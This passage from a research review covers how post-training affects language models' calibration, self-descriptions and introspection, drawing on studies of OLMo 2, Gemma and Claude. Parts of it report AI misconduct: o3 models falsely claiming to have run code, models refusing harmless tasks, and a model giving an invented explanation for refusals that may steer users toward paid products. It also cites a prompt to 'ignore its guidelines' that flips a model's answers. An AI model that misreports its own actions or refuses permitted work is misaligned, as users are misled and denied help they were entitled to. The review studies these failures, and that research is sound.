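DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128 for stated confidence. When the team used the same signals without separating them, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. They also tested RLCR, an earlier method that adds a Brier term to the correctness reward. It did nearly as well on calibration, with an ECE of 0.139, but reached only 56.5% accuracy, which is 3.9 points below ordinary GRPO and 0.9 points below GRPO when that model also had to state its confidence. The gap was larger on some tests. In one set of programming problems, RLCR solved 26.7% and GRPO 32.0%. Honest reporting does not reduce accuracy in theory, but it can still be harder to learn in practice. Other researchers have applied similar rewards to forecasts made before a task.

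### Which stage is to blame

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that reinforcement learning and DPO make models overconfident, while SFT preserves calibration. SFT keeps the base model's objective of predicting text. The reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO move probability toward whatever earns more reward, so over many updates a model can become nearly certain of an answer that earns only slightly more than the alternatives. DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, regardless of their actual probabilities.

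To test this, they trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data and measured token probabilities on seven tasks. For tasks with open-ended answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "Yes".

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
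| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was clearly the best of the three, but GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE. Only DPO's AUROC got worse. Xie and colleagues say that the starting model had already been trained with GRPO, which may have harmed its calibration earlier, but they did not measure the model before that training. Their experiment therefore shows that SFT can improve calibration, but it does not establish that reinforcement learning made it worse.

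The SFT was also unusual because its training data covered the seven test tasks and included questions about whether an answer was correct, so the model practised the judgment that the team later tested. Ordinary example dialogues offer little such practice. Still, the repair was useful in a system the team built to look up documents whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because most of its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased lookups from 1.6% to 83.5%.

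Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence against RLHF in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. They gave two already tuned models further PPO training with a standard reward model. The ECE of token probabilities rose in all four comparisons, for example from 0.122 to 0.178 for Gemma 2 2B on GSM8K. Accuracy also fell in all four, which explains part of the increase in ECE and, in one case, could explain all of it.

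The team then kept PPO but switched to a reward model that had learned to prefer the answers in which the language model had been most confident. ECE fell slightly for one model and rose by less than half a point for the other. PPO alone therefore does not explain the damage to calibration, which also depends on the reward.

By contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that both instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which compares the model before and after post-training as a whole and so can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Part of the disagreement may be over the term "instruction-tuned", which researchers often apply to released models that have also been through preference training and reinforcement learning, whereas Xie and colleagues mean SFT alone. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three Mistral versions, which used repeated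 samples, also suggests that the preference stage hurts calibration.

Stated confidence may respond to training differently than token probabilities do. The Llama 3 8B model that Leng and colleagues started from had been through SFT but not RLHF, and it already stated about 93% confidence on CommonsenseQA while getting 72% right. In the study by Proskurina and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated 47% on the same test. The models and prompts differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence. If it holds up, SFT could be responsible for most of the rise in stated confidence even if it leaves token probabilities well calibrated, and both sides would be partly right. Settling this would require measuring both kinds of confidence after every training stage of one model, which none of these studies did.

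### Claims about actions that never happened

A model can also misreport how it reached an answer. In April 2025, the AI research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had claimed to run code on a computer it did not have. This misrepresented both what the model could do and what it had done, and a user who believes such a claim may mistake a guess for a tested result.

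Transluce's observation shows that o3 invents accounts of running code, but not why. One hypothesis is that o3 learned to do this from outcome-based rewards, which depend only on the final result. If the answer is right, such a reward is the same whether the account is invented or honest. The reward would favour invention only if invented accounts tended to come with better answers, or if a reward model also scored the text and gave invented accounts higher scores because they sounded convincing. Testing this would require versions of o3 from before and after its reinforcement learning.

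Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in o3-mini, a smaller model. They asked it to do things it couldn't do, such as run a program exactly as written and report the result. They interpret its written reasoning as often showing deliberate deception. They suggest the cause is a different part of post-training called deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching models to reason about written safety rules before answering. This too is a hypothesis, and they propose experiments that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

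## Where OLMo 2's statements about itself come from

Outsiders can compare OLMo 2, the Ai2 model family that came before Olmo 3, at different stages of its training, which they can't do with o3. Šekrst used OLMo 2's saved versions and training data to trace one kind of self-report, a chatbot's statement that it is an AI without feelings, opinions or consciousness.

She wrote a fixed set of forty items and ran them on the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, leaving out eight chat questions for the base model. She tested 32 checkpoints (saved versions) from pretraining, when a base model learns to predict text. She then tested the model after SFT, after DPO, and in its released form, which had also been through RLVR. For comparison, she ran the items on 34 checkpoints of Pythia, an older base model with 410 million parameters.

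OLMo 2's pretraining text includes chatbot transcripts, which were not yet widespread when the Pile, Pythia's training text, was collected. Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to learn chatbots' usual denials from these transcripts, before anyone trained it to be an assistant.

### Counting the phrases

That prediction failed, and the training data may explain why. Šekrst counted phrases in the Pile, Dolma (a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text), the example dialogues for SFT, and the answer pairs for DPO. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens (words or parts of words).

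| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | SFT dialogues | DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase is more than 9,000 times as frequent in the SFT dialogues as in Dolma, but it is still rare. It occurs 1,737 times in the roughly 940,000 Tülu 3 dialogues, so at most one dialogue in 540 contains it. The DPO counts cover preferred and rejected answers together, so they don't show whether training on the pairs made the model more or less likely to use a phrase.

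"I don't have access" is the phrase closest to a statement about ability. Unlike the other phrases, it was already common in pretraining text, where most of the people who wrote it presumably lacked access to something like a car or an account. Post-training data contain it only 7 to 15 times as often as Dolma does. A base model's training data therefore include many statements denying access to something, even if almost none of them come from an AI.

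For one item, Šekrst compared the probabilities of six possible next words after "As an AI language model, I don't have", scaled to add up to 100%. After pretraining on four trillion tokens, OLMo 2 gave "access" 96% and "feelings" 0.1%, much as Pythia did. After SFT on 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue, it gave "access" 24%, "feelings" 25% and "opinions" 30%. DPO and RLVR changed these figures little.

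The base model had learned to write about chatbots rather than as one. About 29% of its continuations referred to an AI in the third person, as in "the chatbot replied". Of the continuations written in the first person as an AI, 74% came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot.

The match between the phrase counts and the timing is strong evidence that SFT introduced this way of speaking. But Šekrst did not train a version of OLMo 2 without the phrases, so part of the change could come from other features of the dialogues, such as an assistant who answers every question.

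### What each training stage changed

Ten of the items are propositions, such as "I am conscious" and "I have feelings". Šekrst prompted the model with each one in five wordings and sampled 25 continuations per wording, for a total of 1,250 per checkpoint. She divided the number of continuations that identify the speaker as an AI by the number that refer to an AI in the third person. This ratio was 0.058 in the final base model and 1.95 in the released model.

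The 34-fold change may not come from training alone, because the base model received plain text and the tuned models received the chat format, which also affects confidence. Šekrst ran the tuned models again on plain text to separate the effect of training from that of format. In the table, "claims" and "denials" are the shares of answers to the unframed question that affirmed or denied the proposition.

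| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First- to third-person ratio, chat format | – | 2.34 | 2.42 | 1.95 |
| First- to third-person ratio, plain text | 0.058 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Claims, chat format | – | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Claims, plain text | 30.0% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| Denials, chat format | – | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Denials, plain text | 41.2% | 44.0% | 42.0% | 36.0% |

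On plain text, the released model's ratio was only three times the base model's. Most of the new self-description appears only when the format indicates that an assistant is speaking. Plain text is unfamiliar input for a model trained on chats, so the plain-text run may understate the effect of training. The word-completion result doesn't have this problem, because Šekrst measured it on plain text at every stage.

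Within the chat format, SFT made first-person AI language the default but left claims and denials close to the base model's rates. DPO then halved the claims and raised the denials. These figures come from a crude classifier that counts almost any "yes" as a claim and any "no" as a denial, so the base model's rates partly reflect how common those words are in ordinary text. The comparison between tuned stages is more reliable. Claims fell between SFT and the released model for eight of the ten propositions and stayed level for two.

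Three of those ten propositions are about understanding what one reads, remembering previous conversations, and being made of parameters, rather than about experience or preference. Since only two propositions stayed level, the model must have claimed at least one of these three less often. Šekrst does not give separate results for them, and claiming to remember previous conversations less often would make the model more accurate.

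The released model's answers also depended heavily on wording. It denied the propositions 58.8% of the time when asked directly and 92.0% when first told that it had no inner life. When the latter prompt was given as plain text, the model denied them 48.8% of the time, again close to the base model's rate.

The eight chat questions gave even larger swings. Asked "Are you conscious?", the released model denied it in 23 of 25 samples. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it denied it in 15 and said yes in nine. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 samples, compared with three for the model after SFT alone. The later stages therefore made denial more common when the question was asked directly, but easier to reverse by adding one sentence to the prompt. Samples of 25 are small, but the 95% intervals for 3 and 19 (4% to 30%,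 and 57% to 88%) don't overlap.

Šekrst's classifier found hedging in just 12 of the released model's 1,250 continuations. She stored only the first 300 characters of each, so the classifier would have missed any hedging that came later.

### Self-descriptions that developers chose

OLMo 2 learned to talk about itself mostly as a side effect of training on dialogues written for other purposes, but some developers have trained self-description on purpose. *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (Bellagente, Tow and colleagues, 2024) describes a small open model from Stability AI that received a third training step for this after SFT and DPO. Before that step, the model had trained on more than 800,000 example dialogues but had not learned who made it or what limitations language models have.

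The team had the base model invent 10,000 opening user messages. For each message, they generated a good reply with a prompt whose earlier turns contained correct facts about the model, and a bad reply without that prompt. They trained on the good replies as in SFT. They also trained on the bad replies, but replaced the marker that opens the assistant's turn with a "negative" marker, so the model could learn to give the correct facts after the assistant marker and the uninformed replies after the negative one. This is a deliberate version of what Šekrst found by accident in OLMo 2, where the self-description depends on the assistant's turn. Bellagente and colleagues tested the finished model on general knowledge, other languages and conversation, but did not test whether its statements about its own limits were correct.

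Developers also seem to differ in what they train, judging by the finished models. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* surveyed 115 models with about 40 conversations each. The first turn asked which creative writing prompt the model would choose purely for its own enjoyment. The model then wrote the piece, and the third turn asked it to describe the quality of its thinking while writing. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of first answers and denied having experiences in 18.0% of third-turn answers.

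Denial rates varied widely between models. OLMo 2 denied in 82% to 87% of cases and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models in 82% to 95%, while Meta's Llama models, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 5% in the first turn to 85% in the third. The smallest models in the survey had about 21 billion parameters, so the OLMo 2 it tested was far larger than the one Šekrst traced. All 115 models had finished training, so the survey can't show when the denials arose. But all of these developers post-train their models, and some of the models almost never denied, which suggests that such denials depend on what a developer chooses to train.

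The survey cites earlier experiments as a reason to doubt models' other self-reports. In those experiments, training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Training a model to habitually deny having preferences is much milder, and the survey only proposes the experiment that would test for a similar spillover. The survey also has no way to check whether a model's denial of experience is false.

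Some companies now publish rules for how their models should describe themselves. In January 2026 Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), a long document that it uses in training. Under its rules, Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know something, convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and never create false impressions of itself. Claude should therefore neither overstate nor understate its abilities. Askell and colleagues also write that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports match what is happening inside it.

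OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Spec partly describes how models behave and partly sets a target to train toward. When OpenAI tested how well its models follow the Spec, the later GPT-5 models had overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores cover all kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how often the models described their abilities correctly.

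A written rule can also replace one habit with another. Anthropic's document asks Claude to treat its own consciousness as an open question, and Šekrst points out that the resulting hedges would be as much a product of training as OLMo 2's denials. Similarly, a model might learn to hedge about its abilities by adding "I may be wrong" to every answer, which would satisfy a careless reading of the rule without telling the user which answers to check.

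### From consciousness to ability

Most of this evidence concerns consciousness, feelings and preferences. The traced model is also very small by current standards, and Šekrst warns that a commercial assistant with far more post-training might describe itself quite differently.

The obvious next step is to measure how often models deny abilities they have. A model might say that it cannot browse the web when it has a working search tool, or that it cannot see images when it can read the one the user just uploaded. Users know such replies well, but published rates for browsing, image reading or memory are hard to find. Without those rates, the idea that post-training makes models deny abilities they have is an inference from how they came to deny other things.

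Research on refusals is closely related, but a model that declines a task has not necessarily claimed to be unable to do it. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models mistakenly declined harmless tasks when the prompt assigned them a persona, such as a member of a particular social group. Gemma 2 9B refused to rate politeness in 7.7% of cases and offensiveness in 13.2%. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less often than older ones, while newer Gemma models refused more often.

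*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) is more directly relevant but measures less. It follows long conversations with a single unnamed model that kept refusing in certain areas, especially where a refusal could nudge the user toward a paid product. When the user pointed out the inconsistency, the model said that certain keywords activated different "constraint modes". That explanation is another self-report, and nothing in the conversation shows that such modes exist. The study gives no rate of false denials, and it can't show that RLHF caused the refusals because it has no earlier version of the model for comparison.

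### When "I cannot do this" is evidence

Šekrst proposes two conditions a statement must meet to count as evidence for what it reports. The first, reference, is that the "I" in the sentence must refer to the system that produces it. The second, causation, is that the reported state must help produce the sentence. If a friend at the window tells you that it is raining, the rain is part of the reason she spoke. An old recording of the same sentence has the same content but is not evidence about today's weather.

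By these standards the base model fails on reference, since its "I" usually belongs to a character in a story or to a human speaker. For the tuned model, Šekrst leaves reference open and says that nobody has shown causation. The training data fully explains the wording of the model's statements, and she found no sign that they depend on anything else. This applies equally to "I am not conscious" and "I am conscious", so the denial is no better as evidence than the claim.

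Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to check a web page and it replies, "I cannot do this." The "I" could mean the network alone, the product that combines the network with a search tool, or AI assistants in general. The reply could also derive from another company's product, because some of the Tülu 3 answers came from GPT-4o, and any limits stated in those answers would originally have described GPT-4o's situation.

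To test whether an ability causes a model's statement about it, researchers can change the ability while keeping the question the same. For a skill inside the network, such as fixing a certain kind of bug, they could question two checkpoints of one model, one with the skill and one without, and see whether the answers differ. The test is harder to run cleanly for a tool, because developers normally announce a new tool in the prompt, and a changed answer may be based on the announcement. Such an answer is good enough for a programmer who needs it to be correct, but it doesn't show that the model has any self-knowledge.

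A model fails the test if it gives the same answer with and without the skill, whether that answer is "I can" or "I cannot". A cautious-sounding denial is no more trustworthy than a boast if the model learned both from sample dialogues. Failing the test doesn't prove that the network lacks information about whether it has the skill, because training might also suppress an accurate report.

A fixed statement can still be correct. If a developer knows that a product has no web access and trains the model to say so, the statement reflects what the developer knew when writing the training data. It becomes false if someone adds a search tool without updating the training or the prompt. Stability AI's facts about its model's maker are fixed in the same way, but they are less likely to go out of date than statements about limits.

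The causation condition is also easier to meet for reports of ability than for reports of consciousness. Šekrst's argument about preference training depends on raters being unable to observe consciousness, and so unable to reward accurate reports of it. But raters can often check whether a model can do something by having it try. Meta's refusal training for Llama 3 tested the model's factual knowledge this way, so a trained refusal can still reflect what a model knows.

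## Noticing a planted concept before and after post-training

Šekrst's causation condition is easier to test on a temporary internal state than on a skill, because researchers can switch the state on and off and ask the same question each time.

As a model reads text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words. The remainder, $v$, is a pattern for the concept of bread. Adding it to the activations $h$ of one layer plants the concept:

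$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. It is then asked whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The prompt is the same with or without a planted concept, so its wording doesn't reveal whether one is present.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a planted "bread" pattern makes a model likely to write about bread, and the model could then infer from its own text that the concept was planted. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Lindsey also planted concepts while asking unrelated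 questions whose normal answer is no, and the models did not answer "yes" more often.

The base models often reported a planted concept when nothing was planted, and none did better than chance. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, which share a base model with the released ones but went through post-training meant to minimize refusals. Some gave many false alarms, while some older ones did better than their released counterparts. Post-training may therefore both help and hurt, but the helpful-only and released versions differ in more than refusals.

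### The same question at each stage

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the experiment on open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. Across 500 concepts, at the best setting, the released model reported a thought in about 38% of trials with a planted concept and in none of the trials without one. Detection rates varied widely between concepts, from every trial for "garlic" to none for "silk".

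At every strength but the highest, the Gemma base model said yes in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with a planted concept, compared with 42.3% of control trials, so its answer didn't indicate whether a concept had been planted. Format alone doesn't explain the difference between the base and released models. The base model got the conversation as plain text, and format can change what a model says about itself, but the released model still detected some planted concepts in plain text, without false alarms.

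In Olmo 3.1 32B, the change appeared after DPO. The base model and the SFT model both gave many false alarms, and the SFT model answered yes 11.5 percentage points less often with a planted concept than without one. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero, and the model answered yes 9.8 points more often with a planted concept than without one. However, it both detected and named the concept in only 3.5% of trials.

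The negative figure after SFT looks strange, since a model unaffected by the planted concept should score about zero. Part of the reason may be that another model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as "no". Planted concepts can make answers incoherent, which removes some "yes" answers only from trials with a planted concept.

### What DPO adds

To find out which part of DPO matters, Macar and colleagues trained copies of Olmo on 5,000 of its own preference pairs, changing one thing at a time. All but one copy started from the SFT model.

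| Training | "Yes" rate with a planted concept minus rate without | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | −11.5 points | 1.7% |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO, preferred and rejected labels shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
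| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO, labels reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

SFT on the preferred answers did not produce the effect, so seeing good answers was not enough. Shuffling the labels kept the texts and the loss the same but removed the information about which answer was better, and the effect disappeared. The model therefore seems to need a contrast between better and worse answers that are correctly labeled.

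The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Training on any single subject gave a positive score, from 3.8 points for safety to 14.9 for multilingual text. The multilingual pairs presumably contain nothing about planted thoughts, so DPO is unlikely to have taught the model a stock answer to this question. Macar and colleagues did not find out how DPO produces the ability.

The right-hand column suggests that much of what DPO adds is the ability to answer "no" correctly when no concept was planted. The copy trained by SFT on preferred answers detected and named the concept in 4.6% of trials, compared with 3.5% for Ai2's own DPO model. But it also said yes when no concept was planted, so its correct answers were useless as evidence of detection.

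The result depends on the training settings. When a stronger penalty held Olmo close to its starting point, DPO raised its score only to about zero, so the model still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. On the Gemma base model, the best DPO run scored only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's released model. Most of Gemma's ability must therefore come from something in its post-training that these short runs did not reproduce.

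### What learned refusals hide

Macar and colleagues suspected that another part of post-training works against accurate reports, because a model that learns to deny having thoughts may also deny a planted one. They tested Gemma with and without weakening its learned tendency to refuse, using a planted pattern half as strong as before. Weakening the tendency raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model also named the concept from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models also improved at their best settings, with Olmo 3.1 improving the least.

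Gemma may have produced these figures by needing less evidence before saying yes, without getting better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. Suppose its true false-alarm rate was 0.1% at first, so low that a few hundred control trials would usually produce no false alarms. In the standard statistical model of yes-or-no detection, which assumes that the evidence follows two equally wide bell curves, lowering the threshold until false alarms reach 7.3% would raise detection from 10.8% to about 65%. That is close to what happened, and it fits the idea that refusal training hid an ability the model already had. The same explanation doesn't work for DPO, because a base model that says yes equally often in both kinds of trial can't start telling them apart just by raising its threshold.

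A second experiment targeted the denials by training five released models further with DPO on about 1,000 pairs, in which the preferred answer affirmed some kind of inner state and the rejected answer gave the usual denial. When the preferred answers affirmed having something that plays the role of a feeling, detection improved in all five models, with false alarms near zero. Pairs that taught only emotional language produced many false alarms, and pairs that taught hedging had no effect.

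This is some of the best evidence that a trained denial can spread to a question with a checkable answer, though the two questions are similar, since the prompt refers to "thoughts" in the model's "mind". The improvement also doesn't show that the affirmations were true, because training a model to make an unsupported claim about feelings may remove an obstacle to a correct report about something else.

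A model's activations can contain information about a planted concept even when the model answers no. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it. The probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% without a planted concept to 0.3% with one. But when the team translated each layer's activations into word probabilities, a "yes" signal appeared in the later layers and faded in the last two or three.

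Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% when a concept had been planted, but only to 0.8% when none had. The same document lowered accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, so it doesn't help every model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues list post-training as one possible cause of the fading signal, along with pretraining and the strangeness of the question, but they did not test a base model.

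### How a default "no" gives way

Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's answers to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular things. "Gate" features in the later layers push the model toward "no". They are most active when nothing is planted and weaken as the planted pattern gets stronger. "Evidence carriers" are most common in the layers just after the planted concept, and each responds to disturbances in a particular direction. Some match the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to things like exclamations. Together, the carriers weaken the gates, and if they weaken them enough, the model stops defaulting to "no" and can report a thought.

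The team tested this by changing the gates directly. With a concept planted, resetting the gates to their undisturbed levels cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the disturbed levels into a prompt with nothing planted made the model report a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore help cause the answer. Resetting them had less effect on naming. When the team supplied the opening words of a positive answer, the model still named the concept in 46.2% of trials, down from 57.7%. The evidence carriers are harder to test because there are hundreds of thousands of them and no small group has much effect by itself.

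The gate pattern is much weaker in the Gemma base model, but it remains in the post-trained model when the tendency to refuse is weakened. Post-training thus seems to develop the gates and, separately, a habit of refusing that prevents many correct reports.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the closely related Olmo 3 32B base model's internal representation of one of nine numbered sentences, then asked the model which sentence had changed. At the best setting, it chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Disturbing a slightly later layer cut accuracy to 37.7%. The result doesn't contradict the finding about DPO, because choosing a sentence is a different task from saying whether anything happened. It suggests that preference training may teach a model to use information that pretraining already made available.

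### A planted thought or anything unusual

A model may detect a disturbance without recognizing what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models. When Qwen3 235B reported a thought but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. They argue that the model detects that something is odd and then guesses, and that the planted pattern sometimes pushes it to the right word.

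In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) take the objection further by adding trials in which nothing was planted but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often labelled these trials as injected thoughts. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, these two models and Gemma 3 27B could not reliably tell it apart from an injected thought. This fits a general sensitivity to anything unusual, which need not involve monitoring internal states as such.

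Singh and colleagues also show that models can pass another kind of introspection test using cues in the input. In that test, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better. This criticism doesn't apply to the original injection experiment, where the text is the same whether or not a concept is injected.

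Macar and colleagues answer a simpler objection, that a planted pattern merely pushes the model toward answering "yes". They told Gemma it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the planted word without claiming that anything had been planted. It still detected planted concepts at a moderate rate without false alarms. They also planted the difference between two concepts, subtracting the second from the first and then the reverse. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, at most one of these opposite patterns could trigger it, but both did in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

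This answers the objection that models are simply biased toward saying "yes", but it doesn't show that they can tell planted concepts from odd prompts. Macar and colleagues describe the mechanism as anomaly detection. In reply to Singh's team, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they claim only that a model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own mental states. They leave open whether their hidden signal would distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. On this evidence, a model's report that "something is unusual" is better supported than its report that "someone injected a thought", because an odd prompt can also produce the second report.

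Even the simpler report is unreliable across models. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) found that most models answered yes more often as random disturbances grew stronger, but Olmo 3.1 32B was among the weaker ones. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters and found that none could report changes to its own computation better than chance (pooled AUROC 0.5007). Yet a simple classifier using the activations of two of these models detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. In a third result, Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647, so the answer alone left out information about the alteration.

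Post-training can therefore both create and suppress accurate reports, at least for this narrow ability in an artificial setting, since ordinary users don't plant concepts in a model's activations. None of these experiments tested whether a model that detects planted concepts is better at predicting whether it can fix a bug.

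## Models trained to predict their own answers

Researchers can also test self-knowledge by having a model predict its own ordinary answers. Earlier studies of such predictions had mixed results. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to make these predictions, using questions simple enough for a program to mark.

In one conversation, the model gets the prompt "Complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount", and might answer "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask what the second character of its response would be if it received this prompt. The correct prediction is "u". The second conversation doesn't contain the word "Fuji", and the model must reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers ask for a character because a model could reproduce the whole answer by completing the sentence, without predicting anything about itself.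 They also ask whether the model would continue a number sequence with an odd or an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

Before this training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. The team then trained them on 30,000 examples of that behaviour. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on new datasets with the same types of question. Because the models had already been through post-training, the starting scores show that post-training had not given them this skill, but we can't tell from those scores whether it had reduced any ability they had before.

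### An outsider with the same training

Training on 30,000 examples could teach any model a lot about GPT-4o's habits, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o had privileged access to itself. Binder and colleagues count a correct report as introspection only if a stronger model with the same training data could not make it. Suppose a model correctly reports that it is bad at three-digit multiplication. If its training data included many corrections of its answers to such problems, another model could draw the same conclusion from them, and the report would not count as introspection.

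To test for privileged access, the team trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model's answers on new datasets:

| | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o beat Llama at predicting GPT-4o's answers, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5 predicted its own answers only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than the other model trained to predict them.

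The trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give "a" a 70% probability of being the second character. Training on their own behaviour cut the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3. The training examples included only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they didn't directly teach the models these frequencies.

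Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with earlier layers working out "Fuji" and later layers picking out the "u". Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical of other introspection tests, accept that such a simulated answer can't be recovered from the prompt alone.

### Predictions that follow a change in behaviour

If a model has only memorized facts about itself, its predictions should go out of date when its behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained to predict its own answers and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to other prompts, although the new training included no questions about its own behaviour. Its predictions partly followed the change. On prompts where its answer had changed, they matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

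Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with more practical questions in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer would change if a hint, a framing or a stated user role were removed from the prompt. The explanations it was trained on described its behaviour before this training, but the training shifted that behaviour somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints on exam questions, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.

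This happened only when the training included a penalty for drifting from the original behaviour. Without the penalty, the model's explanations matched its old behaviour better. The penalty may work by keeping the training answers mostly true of the model as it changes, so the model can still usually get them right by drawing on its current behaviour. The team also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which were true of Qwen only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

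Guo and colleagues then copied activations from one prompt into another. When this changed the model's answer, its explanation tended to change in the same direction. The two changes had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation partly reuses the computation that produces the answer.

### Where self-prediction fails

The skill that Binder and colleagues trained was narrow. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. GPT-4o couldn't predict even the third word of its output. These failures make sense if models predict themselves by simulating their own output, because a network can't work through a whole story internally before producing its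 first word.

On some questions, models learned to predict themselves, but no better than other models could. Llama 70B predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts, predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. The training also improved the models' predictions of their next piece of text, but it did not consistently help them answer other questions about themselves and their situation, or coordinate with copies of themselves.

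### Judging one's own sampling temperature

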